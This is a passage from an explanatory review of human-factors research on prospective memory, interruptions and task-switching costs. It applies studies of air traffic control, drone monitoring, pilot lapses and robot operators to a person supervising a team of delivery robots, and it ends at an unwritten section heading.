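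The higher thresholds accounted for the PM cost but helped people catch the cues less than the other two adjustments did. People who had been told that the intention mattered more set a lower threshold for it and suppressed routine answers more strongly when a cue appeared. Suppression best predicted who caught the most cues. The careful group in the Anderson experiment may have gained so little because they adopted the least useful of the three strategies, and their instructions may have discouraged them from using the others.

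### Tasks with less attention to spare

Deciding whether a string of letters is a word does not take all of a person's attention. In one study that Strickland and colleagues cite, people reported less mind wandering when they also had to remember an intention. They may have drawn on spare attention, in which case the ongoing task would lose nothing. A harder ongoing task would leave them no spare attention. Human-factors researchers use the term "red zone" for the range of demand in which an extra task has to take attention from the tasks a person is already doing.

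*Cognitive control and capacity for prospective memory in complex dynamic environments* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated air traffic control. Participants judged whether aircraft would come too close to each other and also had a PM task. The experimenters varied the time pressure and the PM demand. Holding an intention made people raise their thresholds for conflict decisions, but less so under high time pressure. PM cues led them to suppress the routine answers, as in the word experiments.

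At first, people responded to time pressure and prospective memory demand by putting more resources into the work as a whole. Once the demands exceeded what they could supply, they gave more to one task by taking resources from the other. When time was short, they gave the conflict task resources that would otherwise have gone to the prospective memory task.

*Strategic attention and decision control support prospective memory* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), a companion article, divides capacity into "gain", the amount of processing a task receives, and "focus", how well that processing separates right answers from wrong ones. Gain rose with time pressure and PM load up to the limit. Focus was higher for whichever task had priority and lower when people were hurried or had an intention to remember. Someone can therefore work harder overall and still be worse at telling right answers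 from wrong ones.

### Watching ships

*Prospective memory in the red zone* (Strickland, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to our supervisor's job. It simulated watching the sea through the camera of an unmanned aircraft. Three ships at a time crossed the screen in 9 seconds, behind fog and visual noise. Participants clicked to classify each ship as a target if it had at least four of seven features, such as a crane or a mast, and otherwise as a non-target. In prospective memory (PM) blocks, they also had to right-click any ship that carried both a lifeboat and a flag. The analysis covered 35 students, each tested in two sessions.

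The researchers chose 9 seconds because an earlier study with the same display had found that people could manage at that pace. When the ships crossed in 6 seconds, accuracy for target ships fell to about chance.

Remembering the lifeboat and flag made people slower and less accurate at identifying ordinary target ships. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points in the first session and 0.8 in the second. Greater caution alone should not have reduced accuracy, so this drop suggests lost capacity. The PMDC estimates also suggest lost capacity, as the rate for the correct answer fell from 2.48 in control blocks to 2.32 in PM blocks for target ships, but only from 2.30 to 2.25 for non-targets.

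People also became more cautious. In the first session, their threshold for answering "target" rose from 2.00 to 2.32 (measured from the highest possible starting point), while their threshold for "non-target" stayed at 2.21. In the second session, both rose by about 0.12.

Strickland and colleagues measured how much each change contributed by removing them from the fitted model one at a time. The full model predicted 104 per cent of the observed slowing on target ships. It predicted 54 per cent without the drop in rates and 39 per cent without the rise in thresholds. These two reductions add up to more than the full model's prediction, as expected when decision time depends on the threshold divided by the rate (b/v), because a higher threshold adds more time when evidence comes in more slowly. The slowing therefore can't be split into one fixed share caused by caution and another caused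 by lost capacity.

Catching the cue depended more on suppressing the routine answer than on slowing down. When a target ship carried the lifeboat and flag, the rate for the routine answer "target" fell from 2.32 to 0.61. A version of the model with this suppression but without the higher thresholds predicted 95 per cent of the observed PM accuracy for these ships. A version with the higher thresholds but no suppression predicted only 65 per cent. So the participants slowed down for every ship but gained little from it. Strickland and colleagues suggest that the 9-second limit kept them from waiting long enough for the delay to help.

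The large improvement between sessions is a reason to be careful about applying the results to professionals. With more practice, the classification might take so little attention that holding the intention in mind would barely slow it. But the ships arrived in neat groups of three, whereas robots on a map can stall at any moment.

### Making each task harder

The studies with simple tasks differ from the ones with demanding displays in many ways besides difficulty. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, therefore varied the difficulty of both tasks within one experiment. Their 48 participants each judged 1,600 pairs of converging aircraft, with 8 seconds to decide whether a pair would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. On a fifth of the trials, the pair was a cue to press a "redirect" key instead.

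In the easy conflict task, the aircraft would either nearly collide or stay at least 9 miles apart. In the hard version, they would pass either 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart or 6.5 to 7.5 miles apart. The easy PM rule was to redirect any pair in which one aircraft's displayed speed ended in 0 or 5. The hard rule was to redirect a pair if the difference between the two speeds ended in 7, as with 62 and 45. Every participant did all four combinations of conflict task and PM rule.

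With the harder PM rule, people caught 68 per cent of the cues instead of 84 per cent. They also took 3.35 seconds instead of 2.71 to make ordinary conflict decisions, although the aircraft were no harder to judge. The harder conflict task lowered accuracy on conflicts from 87 to 72 per cent but had no detectable effect on how many cues people caught or how fast they responded to them.

The table gives the changes that Boag and colleagues estimated with PMDC.

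| Estimate | Harder conflict task | Harder PM rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of conflict processing | down 0.33 | no change |
| Quantity of conflict processing | down 0.01 | down 0.17 |
| Rate for the redirect response | down 0.11 | down 1.05 |
| Thresholds for conflict decisions | no change | up 0.19 |
| Threshold for the redirect response | down 0.12 | down 0.19 |
| Suppression of conflict answers on cue trials | no change | down 0.13 |

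The evidence for capacity sharing is that making either task harder reduced processing on the other. The harder PM rule lowered the quantity of conflict processing by 0.17, and the harder conflict task lowered the rate for redirecting by 0.11. The largest effects are not evidence of sharing, because aircraft that will pass close to the 5-mile limit give poorer evidence even to someone with nothing else to do, and a subtraction takes longer than reading a digit.

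The evidence for the second effect depends more on the model, because people's average speed and accuracy in redirecting did not change. They may, as the model implies, have processed the cue less efficiently and compensated by lowering their threshold for redirecting.

Boag and colleagues also compared versions of the model by a score that balances fit against complexity. Holding the rates for conflict decisions constant across all four conditions worsened the score by 5,924 points, whereas holding the thresholds constant worsened it by 3,526. They conclude that capacity sharing was more important than proactive control. But the version with constant rates also could not represent that some aircraft were harder to judge. This may account for much of its penalty, so the comparison exaggerates the importance of sharing. In the ship study, where the ships were equally hard to classify with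 and without the intention, holding the thresholds constant worsened the score by 1,140 points, compared with 322 for the rates.

Proactive control helped more with the aircraft than with the ships. Without the higher thresholds, the model predicted fewer correct redirections under the hard rule. People who raised their thresholds more for the hard rule also tended to redirect more accurately, though the correlation was only 0.33. A person with 8 seconds for one pair of aircraft can wait longer than a person with 9 seconds for three ships. But Boag and colleagues note that a controller who delays every decision to help remember an intention may respond too slowly to two aircraft about to collide.

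### Was it the difficulty?

The 2026 results support part of the red-zone explanation. They show sharing in another demanding task, and they show that a more difficult intention takes more from the ongoing task. But if sharing begins when attention runs short, the hard PM rule should have interfered more when the conflict task was also hard. Instead, it slowed conflict decisions by 0.79 seconds when the conflicts were easy and by 0.51 seconds when they were hard, and the drop in quantity was also larger with easy conflicts.

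One possible reason is that both versions of the conflict task, even the easy one, already took all of participants' attention. They may also have had less attention left to give up when conflicts were hard. Boag and colleagues similarly suggest that thresholds rose less with hard conflicts because those decisions were already slow, and delaying them further risked missing the deadline. Participants' workload ratings only weakly support the idea that they were at their limit. The ratings were about 12 on a 21-point scale in the hard conditions and between 10 and 11 in the easy ones.

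The experiment had no clearly easy condition and no block without a PM task, so it could not show whether sharing appears as the work becomes more demanding. To test that, researchers would need to use one display at several levels of load, from undemanding to nearly unmanageable, with and without a PM task at each level. Until then, the claim that sharing depends on demand rests mainly on comparisons between separate experiments, which also differed in their displays, their deadlines and how long each decision took.

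If a supervisor watching eight robots slows down, it seems safer to expect both caution and some loss of capacity than to assume she is only being careful. A drop in the accuracy of her reviews would be the clearest sign of lost capacity. If her reviews were slower but just as accurate, either explanation could be right.

### What the estimates depend on

These conclusions depend on which model parameters the researchers allowed to vary. In both the ship study and the 2026 experiment, they did not let non-decision time vary with the PM task. If people stopped to look for the cue before starting the routine decision, the delay could appear in the model only as a higher threshold or a lower rate. Koslov and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment suggests that people sometimes look for the cue first.

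Under the hard rule in the 2026 experiment, a participant might subtract the speeds first and only then judge the conflict. The rule added 1.42 seconds to correct redirections and 0.64 seconds to ordinary conflict decisions. If everyone had always finished the subtraction first, the two increases should have been about equal. Participants may have subtracted first on some trials, or overlapped the subtraction with the conflict judgment. Strickland and colleagues had suggested adding an occasional separate check to PMDC, but this would make the model much harder to fit.

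PMDC also assumes that people set their thresholds before each decision and keep them constant throughout it. This is plausible for a word that takes less than a second to judge, but less certain for a three-second decision with a countdown on the screen, since people might settle for less evidence as time runs out. Evidence in the model has no natural unit, so researchers must set the scale by fixing one quantity. A rate of 2.32 in the ship study therefore cannot be compared directly with a rate from the air-traffic experiments.

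Boag and colleagues compared their model only with reduced versions of itself, so its good fit does not show that a different kind of model would do worse. They found the correlation between caution and PM accuracy in the same data they used to estimate caution, so it is weaker support than a prediction about new data would be. The four studies of demanding tasks also come from overlapping groups of researchers.

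For the gate call, the most important assumption may be that a person misses a cue because the response to it loses a race against other responses. A supervisor who has stopped thinking about the gate by the afternoon gathers no evidence for calling it, so raising her other thresholds would not help. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that such lapses may occur when cues are very rare, and that PMDC currently leaves them out. About one item in 15 was a cue in their word experiments, about one in 8 in the PM blocks of the ship study, and one in 5 in the 2026 experiment, whereas robot 5 may dock once in a shift.

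## Do robot operators remember deferred actions?

In the ship and aircraft experiments, people watched a screen where a cue appeared about every half-minute or more often. McGuire and Gutzwiller's experiment is closer to robot work. While driving the robot and sorting badges, participants had to remember to press a special key for doctors and to state the room number before leaving each room. The room-number task is more relevant to our supervisor because it resembles a call she has to make when she closes a review.

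### Officers, noise and odd digits

McGuire and Gutzwiller randomly assigned people to high or low stress, and to work with or without a second task. In the second task, participants heard a spoken digit every two seconds and responded on a separate tablet when two odd digits came in a row. They did this while driving and while sorting, in both blocks.

The officers were used to public speaking, a common way to put volunteers under stress, so the high-stress groups instead worked on difficult and sometimes impossible problems before each block, with 30 seconds per problem. The experimenters told them that the problems measured cognitive ability and that everyone's results would be compared. These groups then heard white noise through headphones while they drove and sorted. The low-stress groups had easier problems, were told that nobody was interested in their individual scores, and worked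 without the noise.

The table gives the results for the 101 people in the analysis, 88 of them officers on active duty.

| | Doctors caught | Room numbers stated | Sorting time, control block (ms) | Sorting time, PM block (ms) | PM cost (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress, no listening | 96% | 50% | 721 | 846 | 125 |
| Low stress, listening | 89% | 42% | 1,038 | 1,132 | 94 |
| High stress, no listening | 95% | 68% | 721 | 765 | 44 |
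| High stress, listening | 91% | 79% | 1,039 | 1,118 | 79 |

Stress had no detectable effect on how many doctors people caught. People with the listening task caught 90 per cent of the doctors, and people without it caught 96 per cent. If the listening task made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = .066), so the evidence that the task had an effect is only suggestive.

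Stress improved memory for the room numbers, the opposite of what McGuire and Gutzwiller had predicted. People under high stress remembered 74 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent for people under low stress (p = .002). Listening made no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that moderate stress narrows attention, and that this helps most with intentions that need the most effort.

Holding the two intentions slowed badge sorting in every group, by 6 to 17 per cent. The listening task slowed it much more, by over 300 milliseconds per badge even in the control block. The slowing from the intentions (the PM cost) averaged about 110 milliseconds under low stress and 62 under high stress, a difference that was only just reliable (p = .04). The high-stress groups therefore remembered more room numbers but slowed down less. If stress had made them concentrate on their intentions, they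 would probably have slowed down more. However, they did not need the room number until they had finished the badges, and the PM cost cannot be divided between the two intentions because both applied in the same block.

### How far the officers' scores go

People caught 93 per cent of the doctors overall, but the cue was easy. They had to read the rank or credentials on each badge to tell civilians from military staff, and "M.D." was one of the credentials, so the cue was focal in the sense used earlier. The listening task was also fairly undemanding. McGuire and Gutzwiller cite experiments by Harrison and colleagues in which producing random numbers disrupted this kind of remembering, while a moderately demanding second task did not. A supervisor with a harder cue would probably miss more, as people did under the harder rule in Boag and colleagues' aircraft experiment.

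Participants differed widely in how well they remembered the room numbers. In the low-stress group without the listening task, the mean score was 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.45. When scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean is 0.50, the standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, and it gets that high only if half the people score 0 and half score 1. So most participants must have remembered nearly every room or hardly any. A manager who took the average to mean that each supervisor forgets every other call would be misreading it. Stress may have changed how many people had the instruction in mind at all, rather than how often each of them forgot it.

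The researchers excluded 13 people for forgetting the room-number instruction. If they are counted as having remembered no rooms, overall accuracy drops from about 60 per cent to 53. If most of them came from the high-stress groups, excluding them would also have exaggerated the benefit of stress.

The stress was moderate. During the problems, the average interval between heartbeats in the high-stress groups shortened from 896 to 858 milliseconds, which is a sign of stress, and these groups rated the problems as more stressful than the low-stress groups did (4.0 against 2.8 on a 7-point scale). But the high-stress and low-stress groups did not differ on an anxiety questionnaire, and when participants rated the stress of the experiment as a whole, it was the listening task that raised their ratings, from 2.5 to 3.7. Some of these officers had been on combat tours, so the problems may not have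 troubled them much. The results therefore provide little evidence about supervisors under more severe stress, such as one whose robot has just hit somebody.

McGuire and Gutzwiller planned for 152 participants but had 101. They calculate that with this sample they could expect to detect the stress effect only if it was nearly as large as the one they found, and they call for a larger replication. The smaller sample also weakens the evidence that listening did no harm.

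Their subgroup comparisons need even more caution. The stress effect was statistically reliable only among people with military stress training, which they take as an argument for such training. Yet the scores were almost the same in both groups (74 against 46 per cent with training, 72 against 47 without), and the result differed simply because the untrained group was smaller. The effect also appeared only in people who did the PM block second, and they note that the stress hormone cortisol takes 20 to 30 minutes to peak. However, the work they cite found that cortisol disrupts recall at about that time, so it might explain the timing but not the improvement.

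Finally, the officers drove a single robot, and each time they left it, they sorted exactly 30 badges. They never had to decide which of several robots needed attention, and no robot interrupted them during another task.

### Two papers on interruptions

Air traffic control is closer to supervising a robot team in that one person handles many moving vehicles on a single display. Two papers from one research group seem to disagree about whether interruptions make people forget deferred tasks. Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018) report in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control* that interruptions harmed memory, while Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) report in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* that memory was robust. In both studies, students accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off aircraft leaving it, and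 prevented conflicts, which in the 2019 study meant changing the altitude of one of the two aircraft.

Differences in the deferred action explain most of the disagreement. The 2018 experiments used two deferred actions. In the deferred handoff, participants had to hand off one particular aircraft with a different key from the usual one. In the deferred conflict, they had to remember to return to a conflict between two aircraft and resolve it. Interruptions harmed only the deferred conflict. In 2019, the researchers tested only the deferred handoff. In that version, the aircraft flashed when it was ready for handoff, so participants had to deal with it anyway and could only go wrong by pressing the routine key.

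The interruptions lasted 27 seconds. In the 2018 study, participants saw a blank screen, did a demanding memory exercise, or controlled a second sector. The blank screen made them slower to return to the conflict, and the other two interruptions slowed them no further. But participants were more likely to never return after controlling a second sector than after seeing a blank screen. Some of those who never returned might only have been very slow, so Wilson and colleagues fitted a model of the return times, which indicated that they had forgotten.

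Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, found that the memory exercise was no more disruptive than a blank screen, even though it should have stopped people from rehearsing their intentions. They conclude that the delay in returning to the task seems to come mainly from having to make sense of a display on which the aircraft have moved.

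In the 2016 experiment, participants had to act on the conflict as soon as the interruption ended, but on the handoff about 63 seconds later. Remembering the handoff may have depended on this extra time to recover. The 2019 experiment tested this with 70 students, who each completed 32 five-minute runs. They received the instruction 10 or 50 seconds before the interruption and had to perform the handoff immediately after it or 40 seconds later. Interruptions did not increase errors under any of these timings, so recovery time cannot explain why the handoff was unaffected.

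Wilson and colleagues suggest that the flash may have protected it, or that conflicts are harder because they are more complex. An experiment by Dodhia and Dismukes, described in Dismukes and Nowinski's *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, supports the first idea. They gave people blocks of exam questions and sometimes replaced one block abruptly with another. Participants had to remember to go back to the unfinished block afterwards, and did so only 48 per cent of the time. When a message announced the end of the interruption, they went back 90 per cent of the time. A four-second pause before the interrupting questions raised the figure from 48 to 65 per cent, presumably because people had time to register that they were leaving something unfinished. The air-traffic students always had at least 10 seconds between the instruction and the interruption.

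The gate call is more like the deferred conflict because robot 5's icon does not flash when the robot reaches the dock. Reviewing robot 3's route on a similar-looking map is also rather like controlling a second sector. By this analogy, reviews could well make the operator forget the gate call. But nobody has tested whether people would still remember the deferred conflict after an interruption if the aircraft flashed, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

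### Longer waits

Participants in the 2019 experiment made more errors as the wait for the handoff grew from 37 to 117 seconds. *The Effects of Interruptions and Retention Interval on Prospective Memory*, a conference paper with the same three delays, gives an overall error rate of 33 per cent. It reports that longer waits increased errors only when participants were not interrupted, possibly because switching back to the main display reminded them of the intention. The 2019 analysis does not confirm this, because the effect of the delays did not differ reliably between interrupted and uninterrupted runs.

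Stone and colleagues had found no such effect in an air-traffic simulation with waits of up to 5 minutes. Wilson and colleagues point out that Stone's participants held several intentions at once, so each new instruction may have reminded them of the earlier ones. If so, a supervisor with one gate call to remember could be more likely to forget it than a colleague with several. The delays in both experiments were much shorter than the hours for which she may have to remember the call.

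People also differ in how well they remember deferred actions. Ball (2013) compared young adults with high and low working-memory capacity, which is roughly how much they can keep in mind while doing something else. The low-capacity group remembered fewer intentions after delays of only 6 or 42 seconds, and an interruption during the longer delay widened the gap.

Students also did worse at their other tasks while waiting to make the deferred handoff. They resolved 82 per cent of the conflicts that overlapped with the wait, compared with 88 per cent of the others, and their routine handoffs slowed slightly, from 3.04 to 3.11 seconds. The drop in conflict detection is more worrying for oversight, but the interruptions may have caused part of it. On half the runs, students could not see their own sector for 27 seconds of the wait. Wilson and colleagues seem to have included these runs, since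 they analysed 6,354 of a possible 6,720 conflicts. Every run also included a deferred handoff, so the comparison is between different times within a run, when the traffic may not have been equally difficult.

When asked which task the interruptions had made hardest, 70 per cent of participants named the deferred handoff, which the interruptions had not affected. A company that only asked its supervisors what makes them forget could therefore protect the wrong task.

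Forgetting a third of deferred handoffs is a high rate, and professionals should forget fewer. *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory* (Dolan, 2018) quotes Wilson as saying that expert controllers would forget far less often than his students did. Experts do still forget, sometimes with fatal results.

### Lapses in the cockpit

Dismukes and Nowinski draw on three studies of airline crews, in which researchers observed flights from the cockpit, analysed accident reports, and read a sample of the reports that crews submit about their own errors. Of the 75 error reports that clearly described a memory failure, 74 involved forgetting to do something and one involved forgetting a piece of information. This suggests that expertise protects pilots better against forgetting facts than against forgetting intentions, although the reports do not give the true ratio. Pilots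 who report an error gain some immunity from prosecution, so they have most reason to report errors that could get them into trouble.

Dismukes and Nowinski distinguish five kinds of situation in which pilots must remember to act, and each has a counterpart at the delivery site.

- Some actions do not normally belong at that point in the flight, such as reporting to a controller on passing 10,000 feet. The gate call is like this.
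- Others are habitual steps, such as setting the wing flaps before take-off. Nobody forms a fresh intention to do them. A supervisor who always checks a robot's battery before sending it out relies on the same kind of habit.
- Sometimes a pilot must replace a habit with something else, for example turning to a heading of 330 degrees where the usual departure requires 300. The deferred handoff tested this, as would an instruction to send robot 2 to a different dock today.
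- After an interruption, the pilot has to go back to the unfinished task. The usual mistake is to carry on with the next step, as a supervisor might if a colleague spoke to her halfway through a review.
- Pilots often alternate between two tasks, such as reprogramming the flight computer and watching where the aircraft is taxiing. They report becoming absorbed in the first and forgetting to look up. Reviewing a plan while watching the map carries the same risk.

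Airline crews can forget even habitual steps that they have done thousands of times. In 1994 an airliner ran off a runway at LaGuardia after its crew forgot to switch on the heating that keeps ice out of the airspeed sensor. In 1996 another landed in Houston with its wheels up because the crew had not set the hydraulic pumps to high. Both crews had checklists and a second pilot to catch such errors. Other factors also contributed to both accidents.

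A habit depends on its usual cue. Airline crews usually contact the tower before landing because the previous controller tells them to change frequency at once. Occasionally that controller tells them to wait until they are a certain distance from the airport. Of 13 reports of landing without clearance, 12 involved a delayed instruction of this kind. The crews were good at responding to an immediate instruction but had little practice at remembering to call without one. Our supervisor could forget a task in the same way if the software normally announced each arrival at the dock and one day did not.

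### Remembering to look again

Military drone crews once had to check each aircraft's health readings repeatedly while flying a mission. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, say this relied heavily on prospective memory because no signal prompted the operator to look. They tested the task in a simulated control room with five operators who had 4 to 7 years of experience.

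At first, each operator supervised five drones but could see only one drone's readings at a time. For each drone, the operator compared 13 numbers with a paper checklist, where the acceptable values depended on the stage of the flight. Two more numbers showed the drone's position. Checking one drone took about 5 minutes. Operators found most faults late, and they took about 3 minutes to notice that a drone had left its route.

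Porat and colleagues then changed the display to show all the drones' readings at once and mark each value as normal, a warning or a fault. A check now took 2 minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds. They still took 3 minutes to notice a drone off its route, until a later version added an alert for that and cut the time to 5 seconds.

Porat and colleagues did not record forgotten checks, so their results cannot show whether operators had been forgetting to look or whether the signals solved that problem. If an operator spent 5 minutes on each of five drones, a full round took 25 minutes, and a fault that began just after a check could go unseen for most of that time even if the operator's memory was perfect. The fault markings and the simultaneous display were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated. The same five people used every version, at least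 a month apart, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The route alert is clearer evidence that a signal helped, since the other results stayed much the same when it was added. However, it worked by removing the need to remember, so its effect does not show how well operators would have remembered without it.

These operators also had no mission to fly during the test and only had to check health readings, while crews in the field had to fit the checks around other work.

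### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to combine a robot team, intermittent reviews and a measure of whether operators remember deferred actions. McGuire and Gutzwiller measured this kind of memory but used only one robot. The air-traffic experiments measured it with many vehicles, but the interruptions moved participants to another screen, and participants didn't have to inspect a vehicle's plan. Porat and colleagues used a team of drones and repeated checks, but they measured how quickly operators found faults, not whether they forgot to look.

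A direct test would have supervisors watch eight robots with and without review requests, and with and without a gate call to remember, and would score all three tasks. This would be difficult mainly because a realistic gate call comes once a shift. Suppose reviews reduce the share of supervisors who remember the call from 90 to 80 per cent. If each person had one call to remember, and separate groups worked with and without reviews, researchers would need about 200 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. They would need far fewer if the cue appeared 20 times a shift, but each cue would remind the supervisor to expect the next. Records from working sites might avoid this problem if they showed when each robot docked, when the supervisor called the gate, and which reviews she had open in between.

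## What does a switch cost, and how many robots does that leave room for?

When the supervisor closes robot 3's plan and returns to the map, she needs a moment before she can act on what she sees. One delay matters little, but she may switch between plans and the map dozens of times an hour, and no robot has her attention during these delays. Their length therefore helps determine how many robots she can supervise.

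### Letters and digits

Rogers and Monsell measured switch costs with two simple tasks in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). People saw pairs of characters and classified either the digit as odd or even, or the letter as a consonant or a vowel. In five experiments, they did two digit trials, then two letter trials, and so on. They always knew which task came next, but they were still slower just after a change.

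Too little time to prepare explained only part of the switching cost. The cost shrank as the pause before the next pair grew to 0.6 seconds, but it was still large after a pause of 1.2 seconds. This remaining cost affected only the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can partly prepare for a task in advance but cannot finish preparing until they see an item to perform it on.

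People were also slower, and their switch costs larger, when the pair contained a character that belonged to the other task. A supervisor's map is likewise full of items that belong to other tasks. If she returns to it to look for stalled robots, robot 3's icon may make her think about its route again.

Researchers have two main explanations for the switch cost. Both use the idea of a task set, the mental settings for a task, such as what to look at and which key means what. Swainson, Prosser and Yamaguchi contrast models in which people must reconfigure the task set before using it with models based on priming, in which doing a task makes it easier to do again. A later version of the priming model adds that people remember how they last responded to an item, which helps if they meet it again in the same task but not in a different one. Monsell's review, *Task switching* (2003), concludes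 that both reconfiguration and carry-over from earlier trials seem to contribute.

Any part of the switch cost that comes from priming reflects time saved by repeating a task rather than time lost by switching. A supervisor who strictly alternates between making one plan and looking once at the map would never get that saving.

Either way, these delays are short in absolute terms. If each switch delayed her by a fifth of a second and she switched 100 times an hour, she would lose 20 seconds an hour. Supervisors must therefore lose time mostly to something that letter and digit tasks do not require, such as remembering how far they had got.

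### Picking up the thread

In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) had 96 students plan attacks by simulated tanks, which meant choosing targets and giving each tank enough fuel and munitions to reach and defeat them. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer switched the students to classifying objects on a radar screen as friendly or hostile for 30 to 45 seconds. The resumption lag, from the end of the radar task to the first mouse click in the tank task, averaged 3.8 seconds. Without an interruption, students normally clicked every 1.9 seconds.

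The true disruption may be somewhat larger than this comparison suggests, because Altmann and Trafton lengthened the normal interval by leaving out ordinary gaps of less than a second, such as those within a double click. They also moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the window that the student had been using, so that students couldn't use either as a cue to what came next. The tank display was otherwise unchanged when it came back. The students had nothing new to learn about the tanks, so the delay must have come from recovering their train of thought.

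In *Memory for goals* (2002), Altmann and Trafton had proposed an explanation for such delays. They argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get mixed up with each other. Each goal has a level of activation, and when people try to remember what they were doing, they retrieve whichever goal is most active at that moment. Many earlier theories assumed instead that people keep their goals in a stack, so that when they finish the newest goal, they find the previous one intact underneath.

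The main obstacle to recalling the right goal is the interference level, the expected activation of the most active wrong goal. Suppose the supervisor is checking whether robot 3's route avoids a crowded courtyard, a goal with an activation of 2.0 on an invented scale. An old goal, checking robot 2's battery, is still at 1.4. Robot 6 then gets stuck. While she frees it, the goal of freeing it rises to 2.2 and the goal for robot 3 fades to 1.2. When she has finished, she is more likely to think of robot 6 again than of the courtyard.

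She needs a cue to bring the right goal back. If she had associated the goal with the courtyard's outline on the plan, seeing the outline again might raise the goal's activation by 1.5 to 2.7, above both of its rivals. For this to work, she has to see the outline both while she is putting the goal aside, to form the association, and when she returns. Even then she may fail, because activation fluctuates at random and a wrong goal can briefly have the highest activation.

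Starting a new goal takes time too, because she has to strengthen it until it exceeds the interference level. If she strengthens it too much, it interferes more with the next goal. A review therefore takes her time both when she starts it and when she leaves it. The theory also suggests that a robot team is an especially bad case, since eight similar robots produce many similar goals, and a cue such as a robot's icon may bring several of them to mind.

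The tank experiment tested the theory's claim about cues. A symbol warned students 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before each interruption. During the warning, half could still see the tank display and half saw a blank screen. Students who could see the display resumed faster, but the difference was reliable only with 8 seconds of warning. When Altmann and Trafton combined all four warning times, the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). Longer warnings also seemed to slow down the students with the blank screen, whereas the theory predicts that they speed up those who can see the display. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that interruptions delay people than that the theory correctly explains why.

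Puzzle experiments add some support. In the Tower of London puzzle, people move pieces one at a time until they match a target arrangement. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found the same two effects in three experiments with a different task. Neither effect would be expected if the delay came only from changing task sets, since people have to change back to the old task however long they have been away.

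The supervisor's switching cost therefore varies with the task. Approving a simple plan should disrupt her monitoring less than sorting out a blocked route.

### The robot has moved

The tanks stayed as they were while students were away, but robots carry on working. Suppose the supervisor sends robot 6 towards a footbridge and then spends 40 seconds on another plan. At 1.5 metres per second, robot 6 can travel 60 metres in that time. Even if she remembers her intention perfectly, she doesn't know whether the robot has crossed the bridge, stopped in front of it or taken another route. She has to check before she can tell whether her intention still makes sense.

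The cues may have changed as well. In another series of Tower of London experiments, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed faster if they could take in cues just before the interruption, but had more difficulty if those cues then changed. If the supervisor had associated her goal with robot 6 standing at a particular corner, she loses that cue if the robot has moved by the time she returns.

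Movement could also explain why more complex interruptions caused longer delays in the puzzle studies, whereas a memory exercise delayed Wilson and colleagues' air-traffic students no more than a blank screen did. A puzzle doesn't change during an interruption, so resuming it depends mainly on memory, which a demanding interruption disrupts. Aircraft, however, keep moving during even an easy interruption.

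Engineers who study robot teams count some of this work as part of serving a robot. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) divide an interaction into understanding the robot's situation, deciding what to tell it and entering the command. Understanding the situation can itself take several steps. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes a simulated search for disaster victims. An operator who spotted a victim in a small camera picture had to select the robot, find it on the map and work out which way it and its camera were facing. Operators sometimes drove the robot a little just to see which way its icon moved.

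Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up on its situation, so she has to turn to it before the problem becomes serious.

### Changing plans for a team

In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), Squire and Parasuraman timed people's switches between actions as they supervised four or eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants were slower when they changed from one kind of action to another than when they repeated the same one.

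Operators also took longer to switch when the robots' level of automation was high than when it was low. Squire and Parasuraman conclude that designers should consider how automation affects switching, as well as how many robots an operator can supervise.

Automation may slow a switch because people who have not been steering the robots know less about what the robots are doing. Or commands to highly automated robots may simply take longer to select, whether or not the person has just changed tasks. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to subtract the time a command takes when the task repeats from the time it takes after a switch, at the same level of automation.

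A bigger problem is that participants decided when to switch. In the experiment with letters and digits, the schedule determined each change, so a change differed from a repetition only in what had come before. In a game, people change what they are doing because something has happened. They may first have to notice it and decide how to respond, and the measured switch cost may include some of that thinking. The game could also underestimate the cost for a supervisor, because people who choose when to switch can finish a thought first, whereas a supervisor whose screen flashes in the middle of a review cannot. Lewis and colleagues found that operators who could choose which faulty robot to help did better on several measures than operators whom the software sent to one robot at a time in order of arrival, though the researchers could not establish why.

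The number of robots did not affect the switch cost, but switching can still be more of a burden with eight robots than with four. If each robot needs a decision every two minutes, eight robots need twice as many decisions as four, so the supervisor incurs the same switch cost twice as often.

The experiment also compared switching tasks with repeating one, not switching robots with staying on one. A supervisor who approves robot 3's plan and then robot 5's repeats a task but still has to learn where robot 5 is.

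Another experiment suggests that people who rely on automation may also be slow to realise that they need to switch. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They sometimes steered the robot directly and sometimes set waypoints for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alarm, people took longer to notice and deal with a stuck robot when it had been following waypoints than when they had been steering it. An alarm removed the difference.

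### How many robots fit into a minute

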